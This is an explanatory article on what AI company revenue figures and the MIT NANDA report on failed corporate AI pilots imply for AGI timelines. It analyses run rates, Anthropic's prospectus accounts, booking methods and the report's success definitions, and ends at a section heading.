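# AI company revenue growth and failed corporate AI pilots as evidence about AI timelines

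## Two measures of AI adoption that seem to disagree

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually that of human experts in most mental work. Forecasters argue about them using test scores, computing power, and two kinds of commercial evidence: AI companies' revenue and whether the firms that buy AI get measurable benefits from it. In August 2025, the two kinds of commercial evidence seemed to contradict each other.

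In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $13 billion, up from $2 billion at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). On August 18 Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, reported in the business magazine Fortune that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before an organization decides whether to use it widely. The figure came from researchers at MIT's Project NANDA, who had looked for an effect on profits and mostly found none. Two days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on television that July had been the company's first month with $1 billion in revenue. She also said that OpenAI was struggling to find enough chips to meet demand, according to Crouse's *OpenAI Can’t Get Enough Compute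 Even With $1B Revenue in July* (2025).

On August 19 shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 3.5% and those in the software company Palantir fell nearly 10%. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, traced the sell-off partly to the MIT report and partly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had just compared the excitement over AI to the dotcom boom. Few people had examined the report closely by then, as Wiblin (2026) pointed out on a podcast.

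### Short and long timelines

Most AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, loosely defined as AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Forecasters make this definition more precise in different ways. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), set the bar at AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets a higher bar: AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of all economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. That would seem to include nursing and plumbing as well as accounting. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen over the next twenty years and still give different years for AGI.

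In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud on a mountain. From the valley, they can see the cloud and talk sensibly about entering it. Once they are in the haze, they can't agree on whether they are inside the cloud yet. Ord thinks AI has reached the haze. He mentions a *Nature* article arguing that existing models already count as AGI, though he would set the bar a bit higher.

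Short-timeline forecasters expect AGI within about five years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sees an even chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

Long-timeline forecasters expect AGI to take a decade or more. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organization Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median year for the full automation of remote work. Patel roughly belongs in this group too. In December 2025 he expected AGI "in the next decade or two", although he finds that prospect astonishingly close. Ord credits the AI policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that ten to twenty years used to be the short view, when the long view was that nobody could see any sign of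 AGI in the next thirty.

The two groups also overlap more than their labels suggest. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050, so he gives Erdil a real chance of being right. Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue over short versus long timelines, and that nearly everyone should hold a wide spread of dates (his own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038). That is sensible advice for planning, but it doesn't settle how far a given piece of evidence should shift the spread. People at either end have disagreed about that when looking at the same market.

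### Why forecasters look at customers

AI companies can train for benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models, so benchmark scores may not settle the matter. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and sample answers in the skills that benchmarks test. Such training makes a high score weaker evidence of how well a model would do in a job, just as it would for a student who had spent a year drilling past exam papers.

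Even a perfectly clean score would still have to be linked to AGI somehow. METR, a research organization, measures how long a task can be (in the time a human expert would need) before AI systems start to fail at it. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, considers this a large improvement on older methods, such as a 2020 forecast that compared the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain. But METR needs tasks with unusually clear goals, and he points out that results on them may not carry over to ordinary jobs, which are messier.

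Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, ran into a version of this problem. It forecasts the date of a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its first model estimated the date from METR's measurements. The group now concedes that this method has "huge weaknesses", one of which is that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. You and Bye (2026) mention in *An update on AI's most important number* that the group has since proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and of AI research.

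Revenue appeals to forecasters because customers spend their own money. Schubert argues that a charge of hype is much more plausible against share prices, which are bets on the future, than against consumption, where a sceptic has to claim that people who use AI every day are wrong about what it is worth to them. Epoch AI's You and Bye likewise call revenue a "real-world handle on the usefulness" of current models.

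Long-timeline forecasters also look at usefulness, and some find less of it than test scores had led them to expect. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending more than a hundred hours on small AI tools for his own production work. He wanted models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, self-contained jobs, with text as both input and output, suit language models about as well as any work does. He rated the models five out of ten and lengthened his timelines. By December he had generalized the complaint, saying that models were becoming "more impressive" at the pace short-timeline forecasters had predicted but "more useful" at the pace long-timeline forecasters had predicted.

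One man's hundred hours with early-2025 models is thin evidence, and the models have improved a great deal since. Customer spending is much broader evidence, but the manager who signs the contract is often not the person who uses the tool, and managers can buy software because a competitor did. Even money well spent may not be evidence about AGI. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, asked whether anyone would really argue that narrow AI couldn't make a lot of money by being good at a few profitable things, even if it led nowhere near AGI.

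### Capability, adoption, revenue and return

Much of the argument confuses four quantities that can change independently. Capability is what a model can do. Adoption is who uses it, and how much. Revenue is what the sellers earn. Return is what the buyers gain. A firm can measure its return when it can identify an effect on its profits and attribute it to the tool. "AI isn't working for business" might mean that the models are weak, that staff don't use them, or only that nobody can find the benefit in the accounts.

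A hypothetical freight company with 2,000 employees buys an AI tool that reads shipping papers and drafts customs declarations. It pilots the tool with 200 clerks for six months, at $50 per clerk per month.

Before signing, the company tests the tool's capability on 500 old declarations. The tool gets 450 right, which is a respectable result.

All 200 clerks receive accounts. In the first week 150 of them try the tool, and by the sixth month 50 use it every day. Adoption is therefore 100%, 75% or 25%, depending on whether one counts accounts, people who have tried the tool, or daily users.

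The vendor bills $10,000 a month. From the first invoice, it can report $120,000 of run-rate revenue from this customer, but it will collect only $60,000 if the customer does not renew after the six-month pilot.

Return is harder to measure. Suppose that each of the 50 regular users saves 40 minutes a day. At a wage of $30 an hour, that time is worth about $1,000 a day, or $250,000 over a working year, which is more than twice what the tool would cost for the same year. But the company still employs the same clerks at the same wages and ships the same amount of freight. The clerks use the time to answer their e-mail sooner and go home on time. The tool appears in the accounts only as an expense, so the finance director records no measurable return, and a surveyor would count the pilot as a failure.

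Suppose the vendor swaps in a better model, which gets 490 of the 500 declarations right, and nothing else changes. Capability has jumped, but adoption, revenue and return hardly move. The company is still liable for the ten wrong declarations, and because nobody can tell in advance which ten they will be, the clerks still check all 500.

The company could instead renew the contract with the old model and leave four posts empty as clerks retire, which is roughly the labour that the tool saves. The wage bill would fall by $240,000 a year against a software bill of $120,000, so the failed pilot would become a success without any change to the software.

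Or suppose other freight companies hear about the tool and sign up. The vendor's revenue multiplies, again with no change in the model. This last case is diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into everyday use.

### From adoption to AGI

A forecaster needs to work out what each of these quantities implies about how near AGI is. The freight company example shows that this is hard because there can be more than one reason for revenue to rise or for a return not to appear.

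You and Bye attribute AI revenue growth to better models and to diffusion, and they think both have mattered a lot. If the models stopped improving tomorrow, they would still expect revenue to grow for a while as more people adopted what already exists. So fast revenue growth doesn't by itself show that models are getting closer to human ability. They want to know whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve. If it does, revenue can keep growing for as long as the models improve. Alternatively, demand for this whole kind of AI could saturate, as it has for other technologies, and growth would slow even while the models got better.

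A pilot's failure to produce a return is just as ambiguous. Estrada reported that the NANDA researchers blamed a "learning gap" in tools and organizations, not the quality of the models. If they are right, the failed pilots are mainly evidence about companies, and AGI could still be close. Patel disagrees and calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack. He argues that firms hire people all the time, and a real AGI would be easier to bring in than a new employee.

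Forecasters who could all see the same market may have relied on different figures from it partly because they define AGI differently. Kokotajlo's milestone is about ability, and an AI system could match the top experts at virtually every cognitive task some time before it affected any company's finances. A forecaster with that milestone uses adoption to check the benchmarks, and fast-growing revenue is an encouraging result. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes cost-effectiveness in its milestone. A forecaster who adopts that milestone has to care about what buyers gain, and many pilots with no measurable return look like direct evidence that it is some way off.

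Both sides of the timelines debate cite revenue, so differences in definition can't fully explain the disagreement. People who use revenue to argue for short timelines point to how fast it is growing, while Patel points out that it is still small compared with the wages of the world's knowledge workers, which he estimates at tens of trillions of dollars a year.

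## How fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew, and what the figures count

Almost every revenue figure that forecasters quote is a run rate, which takes revenue measured over a short period and projects it over a year. Outsiders had no accounts to check these figures against until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, came out. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures still come from executives' remarks and from people who know what it tells investors.

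### How a company works out its run rate

The simplest way to calculate a run rate is to multiply one month's revenue by 12. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who attributes her description of Anthropic's method to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies by 13, then adds one month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and using a fixed period keeps a short February from looking like a drop in usage.

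OpenAI also calculates annualized revenue by combining active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. No accounting rule defines annualized revenue, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written for investors before the filing, warns that some companies annualize bookings (signed orders) instead of revenue.

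In this projection, subscription revenue is more predictable than usage revenue, since most people who paid $20 this month will pay it again next month. Suppose a bank has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrite thirty years of old software, and the job costs $10 million over four weeks. Those four weeks add $130 million to Anthropic's run rate. When the job ends, the bank goes back to spending very little, without having cancelled anything. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

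A run rate can also be too low. If sales keep growing by 20% a month, average sales over the last 28 days reflect the level about two weeks ago, and revenue over the next year will be far higher than projected.

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $240 on January 1 for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $20 each month. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be much higher than its recognized revenue for the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its recognized revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue may overstate the first company's relative revenue by a factor of two.

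People also annualize growth rates. InterCapital repeats a remark by Dario Amodei that Anthropic's business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled that quarter. Tripling every quarter for a year would be 81-fold growth, so Amodei was almost certainly describing an annualized rate.

### The run rates from 2023 to late 2026

Anthropic has often announced its run rate, usually when it was raising money or signing a large deal. Willison (2026) collected several of these announcements, and Augment gives the one from February 2026. Anthropic also confirmed two figures to Reuters in 2025, which Inc. Russia (2025) reported along with one from OpenAI. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports the latest Anthropic figure, which comes from an amendment to the prospectus. OpenAI has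 published fewer figures, so some of its entries in the table are the combined totals that You and Bye give for the two companies, minus Anthropic's run rate.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion (Epoch AI's compilation) | $0.09 billion (InterCapital) |
| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion (by subtraction) | $1 billion (InterCapital) |
| August 2025 | $13 billion (company statement) | over $5 billion (company statement) |
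| October 2025 | no figure | nearly $7 billion (company statement) |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion (by subtraction) | about $9 billion (company statement) |
| February 2026 | no figure | $14 billion (company statement) |
| Start of April 2026 | about $25 billion (by subtraction) | over $30 billion (company statement) |
| May 2026 | no figure | over $47 billion (company statement) |
| End of July to August 2026 | over $40 billion (press reports) | $65 billion (unnamed source) |
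| End of September 2026 | close to $50 billion (company statement) | about $71 billion (worked back from filing) |
| End of October 2026 | no figure | about $81 billion (filing) |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion (unnamed sources) | no figure |

Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which had started out much larger. You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together, since which one is ahead matters less to a forecaster who wants to know how much the world is paying for advanced AI. Few other firms would change the total much, because every other company that mainly develops models had a run rate below $1 billion when You and Bye last found figures.

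The combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, from about $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and 4.7-fold in 2025, to $30 billion. It then grew 3.5-fold in less than eight months, reaching $105 billion by August 2026. You and Bye's chart annualizes this last increase to 7.5-fold a year, which assumes that growth continues at the same rate for the rest of 2026.

They conclude that both companies are growing about as fast as, or faster than, any company of their size ever has. They write that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely double it in a year. They quote the newsletter Exponential View on the usual pattern in software, where growth spikes when a product first catches on and levels off a year or two later. The industry's largest companies have recently grown 20% to 30% a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still more than doubling their revenue each year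 when it was in the tens of billions of dollars.

Epoch AI takes most of the revenue figures in its database from press reports and warns that the dates and amounts may be inaccurate. An error of 10% or even 20% would matter a great deal to an investor choosing between the two companies, but it would be small compared with fiftyfold growth in under three years.

### Gross and net booking

The combined total also mixes two ways of counting sales. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out computing power. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI company.

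Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, illustrates the difference with a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's fee as an expense, which is called gross booking. On certain partner sales, OpenAI books only its own share, which is called net booking. If the provider keeps $30 of such a sale, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $70, though either company would be left with $70 after the provider's fee.

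Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, said the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic justifies its method on the grounds that it is the primary provider and the cloud companies are its distribution channels.

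Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, then corrected the figure to $50 billion nine days later. Her sources said the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. If they are right, gross booking would add about $20 billion, or 40%, to OpenAI's figure.

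There is another explanation for the $20 billion gap. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, which draws on the Financial Times, investors had estimated OpenAI's sales at about $40 billion in August, then heard that revenue had grown by about 70% and applied that percentage to their own estimate. That gives $68 billion without any conversion from net to gross, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the choice between net and gross changes reported revenue.

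Anthropic's prospectus supports a better estimate of how much gross booking adds to its own revenue. Cloud partners brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. The year-earlier fees were at most $120 million, because that was the total Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025. The fees in the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Without them Anthropic would have reported about $13.5 billion, so gross booking makes its revenue look about a fifth larger than net booking would.

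At the same ratio, Anthropic's $81 billion run rate would be about $67 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion. Its growth would hardly change, since first-half revenue rose 14-fold on Anthropic's method and would have risen 12- or 13-fold on the other. The booking method matters for comparing the two companies and valuing their shares, but it accounts for little of the growth that forecasters are arguing about.

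It also makes OpenAI's supposed 40% look odd. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and much of its business presumably doesn't go through a cloud provider. For gross booking to add twice as much as it does at Anthropic, OpenAI's partners would have to keep a far larger share of each sale. They may, but the simpler explanation is that the 40% comes from multiplying the wrong numbers.

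A separate complaint is that the money circulates among the same companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent data centres to it and resell Claude. Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". But when Amazon resells Claude to a manufacturer, the manufacturer pays because it wants to use Claude. The complaint is stronger when the cloud companies buy Claude for their own use.

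### Checking the run rates against Anthropic's accounts

The October filing covered the period through the end of June. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter because on November 13 the June accounts would have become too old to use. Anthropic recognized $11.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic recognized $2.5 billion in the same nine months of 2025.

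A sound run rate from the middle of a quarter should be roughly four times that quarter's revenue. In late May, Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Four times its second-quarter revenue is $46.2 billion. The same check is possible for five quarters, using the full year's revenue minus the first nine months' for the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue times four | Run rates from around that time |
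|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion | over $5 billion (August) |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion | nearly $7 billion (October), about $9 billion (year-end) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (February), over $30 billion (April 6) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | over $47 billion (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (end of July), about $71 billion (end of September) |

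The run rates match recognized revenue well, so Anthropic apparently did not base its figures on its best weeks. The worst match is in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic recognized rather more revenue than its February announcement implied. One would expect a run rate based on a 28-day window to be too low in a quarter when revenue grew so fast.

OpenAI's figures pass a rougher version of the test. The Straits Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI told investors its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year before. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, in line with the run rate in August. A third of that is about $13 billion, the run rate OpenAI gave in August 2025. But nobody outside the company can see how it calculated the $10 billion.

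These figures have not all been checked to the same standard. US rules require a company that lists its shares to publish audited annual accounts, so the $4.59 billion for 2025 comes with an auditor's opinion. Companies can file interim results without an audit, and usually do, so it is safest to treat the figures for the three quarters of 2026 as unaudited. The accounting rules don't cover run rates, even in a prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, doesn't vouch for a prospectus, and the cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in a funding announcement.

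Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion, the largest public offering ever, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times. The shares fell below their listing price and later traded 45% above it.

### The slowdown in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.8 billion, or 144%, in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion, or 47%, in the third. Because the dollar increase also shrank, the larger base doesn't fully explain the slower percentage growth.

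Growth of 47% a quarter is enormous by ordinary standards. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by about 4.6. At 144% a quarter, revenue would have multiplied by 35, and Anthropic would have been earning at a rate of more than $1.6 trillion a year by mid-2027. Growth had to slow at some point, and forecasters want to know how far the growth rate will fall.

The accounts also show an earlier, temporary slowdown. Growth fell to 76% in the third quarter of 2025 and 48% in the fourth, which was almost the same rate as in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI noticed a similar slowdown in the run rates. Anthropic grew about 10-fold a year across all of Epoch's data, but a line that bent in July 2025, to 7-fold a year, fitted somewhat better. After the fourth quarter, growth in the accounts rose to about 130%, although someone reading them that winter could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic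 was maturing. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision, had become good enough for their use to take off around the time that Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025.

They see a precedent in ChatGPT. OpenAI had about $28 million in revenue in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 lifted its run rate past $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may be producing a similar surge and slowdown. In August, You and Bye saw possible signs of the slowdown. The two companies' combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, then took about four months to double again, though they warned against reading much into such rough dates.

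Quarterly revenue shows a change of pace late, because comparing the third quarter with the second is roughly comparing mid-August with mid-May. The run rates suggest that the sharpest slowdown came late in the summer. Anthropic's run rate went from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, a pace of only 1.7-fold a year. Growth picked up again in October, when the run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%. The July figure comes from an unnamed source, and Rzeczpospolita describes the October one as an adjusted run rate, so Anthropic may not have calculated the two in the same way. But if the two are even roughly comparable, the 4.6-fold pace is an average of a fast early summer and a slow late summer.

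OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic together recognized about $27 billion in revenue, up about 48% from a little over $18 billion in the second quarter. If that rate held for a year, their combined revenue would grow a little under fivefold, close to the 4.7-fold growth of 2025. Their growth therefore seems to have slowed from its early 2026 pace to about its 2025 pace, which You and Bye had already called record-breaking.

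OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, as it had been two months earlier, and was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed this largely on the weak debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. With Anthropic's latest figure included, the two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion, more than four times the total at the start of the year.

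Anthropic's own slow quarter has several possible causes, and they mean different things for AI timelines.

Competition affects each company's revenue. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic had a difficult period. Users disliked several of its models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively. Customers who switch between the two companies don't change total demand for AI, but lower prices reduce the revenue from the same amount of use.

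Another is a shortage of computing power. Anthropic said customers had wanted more than it could supply, and it had to buy extra capacity at short notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Revenue is a poor measure of demand when supply limits sales.

It is also unclear how much of the revenue came from other developers who pay for a model's answers and use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, but its November 2 amendment gave no further detail on how much revenue is at stake, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). A forecaster who treats revenue as a sign of usefulness at work would want to count sales to an insurer processing claims with Claude, but exclude sales to a rival copying it.

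The last possibility is that demand for the current generation of models is running out, which would most encourage forecasters with long timelines. Anthropic's $10 billion in October counts against this. OpenAI's flat sales in autumn fit it better, but its sales had surged after the well-received launch of GPT-6 in September and stalled after a disappointing launch. That looks more like customers responding to the quality of the models than demand running out.

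### Profits, and a loss of $104 billion

As far as its accounts show, Anthropic sells AI for more than it costs to run, which makes its revenue stronger evidence of usefulness than if it were selling at a loss. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and received $16.3 billion from them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. A year earlier, Anthropic kept only 12 cents after serving costs. It has made operating losses mainly because of training and research, which use most of its computing power.

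Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives two main causes for the loss. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its usual multi-year ones. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations, though it paid out no cash for this in the quarter. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

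The net loss is much larger, at $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $104 billion over nine months. Nearly all of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares.

Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a start-up worth $100 billion and may exchange the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, that 1% is worth $3 billion. Under accounting rules, the company must record the $2 billion increase in what it owes as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders own a slightly smaller part of a much more valuable company.

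The same thing happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by the end of May. At the lower valuation, Amazon's notes alone were worth $42.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Changes in the value of the notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss, and for about $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter. This charge grew with the valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Most of the rest of the nine-month loss also came from accounting, in this case for financing agreements with partners.

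Zvi suggests treating the notes as if the lenders had already converted them, and points to Anthropic's cash instead. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It has raised $141 billion since its founding and still had about $131 billion of that money before the listing.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, which cites The Information. But the loss is shrinking relative to revenue.

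Both companies have also ordered computing power on the assumption that revenue will keep climbing. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments worth about $895 billion, most of which is due years from now. But $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is nearly a full year's revenue at September's run rate.

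## What the 2025 MIT report measured

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that businesses had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return". The researchers produced the report with Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that develops technical standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and labelled the findings preliminary.

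The research ran from January to June 2025. The team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The sample wasn't random, and the team acknowledges that organizations willing to discuss their troubles with AI may differ from those that decline. The report includes the interview questions but not the survey questions. It also doesn't give the number of large firms among the 52 organizations or the number from each industry.

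### What counted as success

The report defines success in two ways. A note under the main chart counts a custom tool as successfully implemented if users or executives "have remarked" that it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, on profit and loss, or on both. This definition relies on interviewees' judgment and doesn't require a check of the company's accounts. The report also doesn't specify how large an effect had to be to count as marked, or how long it had to last to count as sustained.

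The appendix defines success as a company taking the tool beyond the pilot phase "with measurable KPIs". KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the numbers a company uses to track its work, such as the average time it takes to answer a customer. The authors say they also measured return on investment six months after the pilot and adjusted it for department size, but they don't explain how they did either.

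The hypothetical freight company's customs tool could pass or fail, depending on which of the report's measures is used. Its clerks saved 40 minutes a day, but the wage bill stayed the same. The tool would count as a success in the chart if the head of customs told an interviewer that her staff had become much faster. It would fail the appendix's test if the company then let the contract lapse at the end of the pilot. According to the report's summary, most pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, and by that standard the tool fails however fast the clerks become.

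A tool could thus count as a success in the chart without affecting profits, and one that fell short of a "marked and sustained" effect could still have paid for itself. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, noticed this within days of the first headlines. He wrote in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025) that "unsuccessful" here explicitly does not mean "zero returns".

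Wiblin calls the bar "insanely high" because a project that broke even, or was on course to pay off the following year, would count as a failure. The wording is demanding, but the standard of proof is much looser, since a remark from an enthusiastic manager could be enough for a project to count as a success.

Six months is also a short time for a large company. Challapally and colleagues report that firms with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the best mid-sized firms took about 90 days. The interviewers asked about pilots launched since January 2024 and finished their work in June 2025. A large firm that started a pilot in late 2024 would typically not have fully implemented it by then. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the short period may understate the success of slower projects.

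### The denominator

The 5% comes from a chart that shows what share of organizations reached each of three stages of adoption. The chart gives separate figures for general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and for custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular task such as reviewing contracts.

| Share of organizations that | General-purpose chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
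| investigated one | 80% | 60% |
| piloted one | 50% | 20% |
| successfully implemented one | 40% | 5% |

Out of every 100 organizations, 40 never looked into a custom tool, 40 looked into one but didn't pilot it, and 20 ran a pilot. Five of those 20 succeeded, a success rate of 25%. The 95 supposed failures are the 15 organizations whose pilots fell short and the 80 that never ran one.

This is the most natural reading of the chart, but it's hard to be sure because the report variously gives 5% as the share of organizations that reached production, the share of custom tools that did, and the share of pilots "extracting millions in value". Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that he couldn't tell whether the 5% referred to the whole sample, those that had investigated AI, or only those that had piloted a custom tool.

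If the chart counts organizations, the 5% has to be a share of all the organizations in the sample, not just those that ran a pilot. According to the report, the chart's figures come from individual interviews, which were held with people at 52 organizations. Five percent of 52 is two or three organizations. Only about ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and 5% of ten is half an organization.

For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues themselves divide by the number of pilots. They give a pilot-to-implementation rate of about 83%, which is roughly 40 divided by 50. The same division gives 25% for custom tools, but they don't report that figure. One paragraph before the chatbot rate, they refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

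The 25% is also uncertain. If three of ten organizations succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For three of 52, it runs from about 1% to 16%. Both calculations assume a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The report says confidence intervals were calculated "where applicable" but includes none.

The 25% figure doesn't support Wiblin's suggested headline that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". The chart counts organizations rather than applications, and a firm with one success in eight pilots would presumably appear as a success. A remark about productivity was also enough to qualify, so nobody outside the research team knows how many of the few organizations counted as successes made any money from their tools.

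The interviewers asked each organization how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it now used at scale, which would have given a failure rate for pilots. They also asked whether the organization had seen a measurable return from any generative-AI project. The report includes neither set of answers. Werbach found this "deeply suspicious", because the authors would have had every reason to print the result if 95% of respondents had reported no return.

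The claim of zero return is also true only if every chatbot was worthless, even though 40% of organizations had successfully implemented one. The report set chatbots aside because they "primarily enhance individual productivity", yet it counted a gain in productivity as success for custom tools.

### How "no measurable effect" became "failed"

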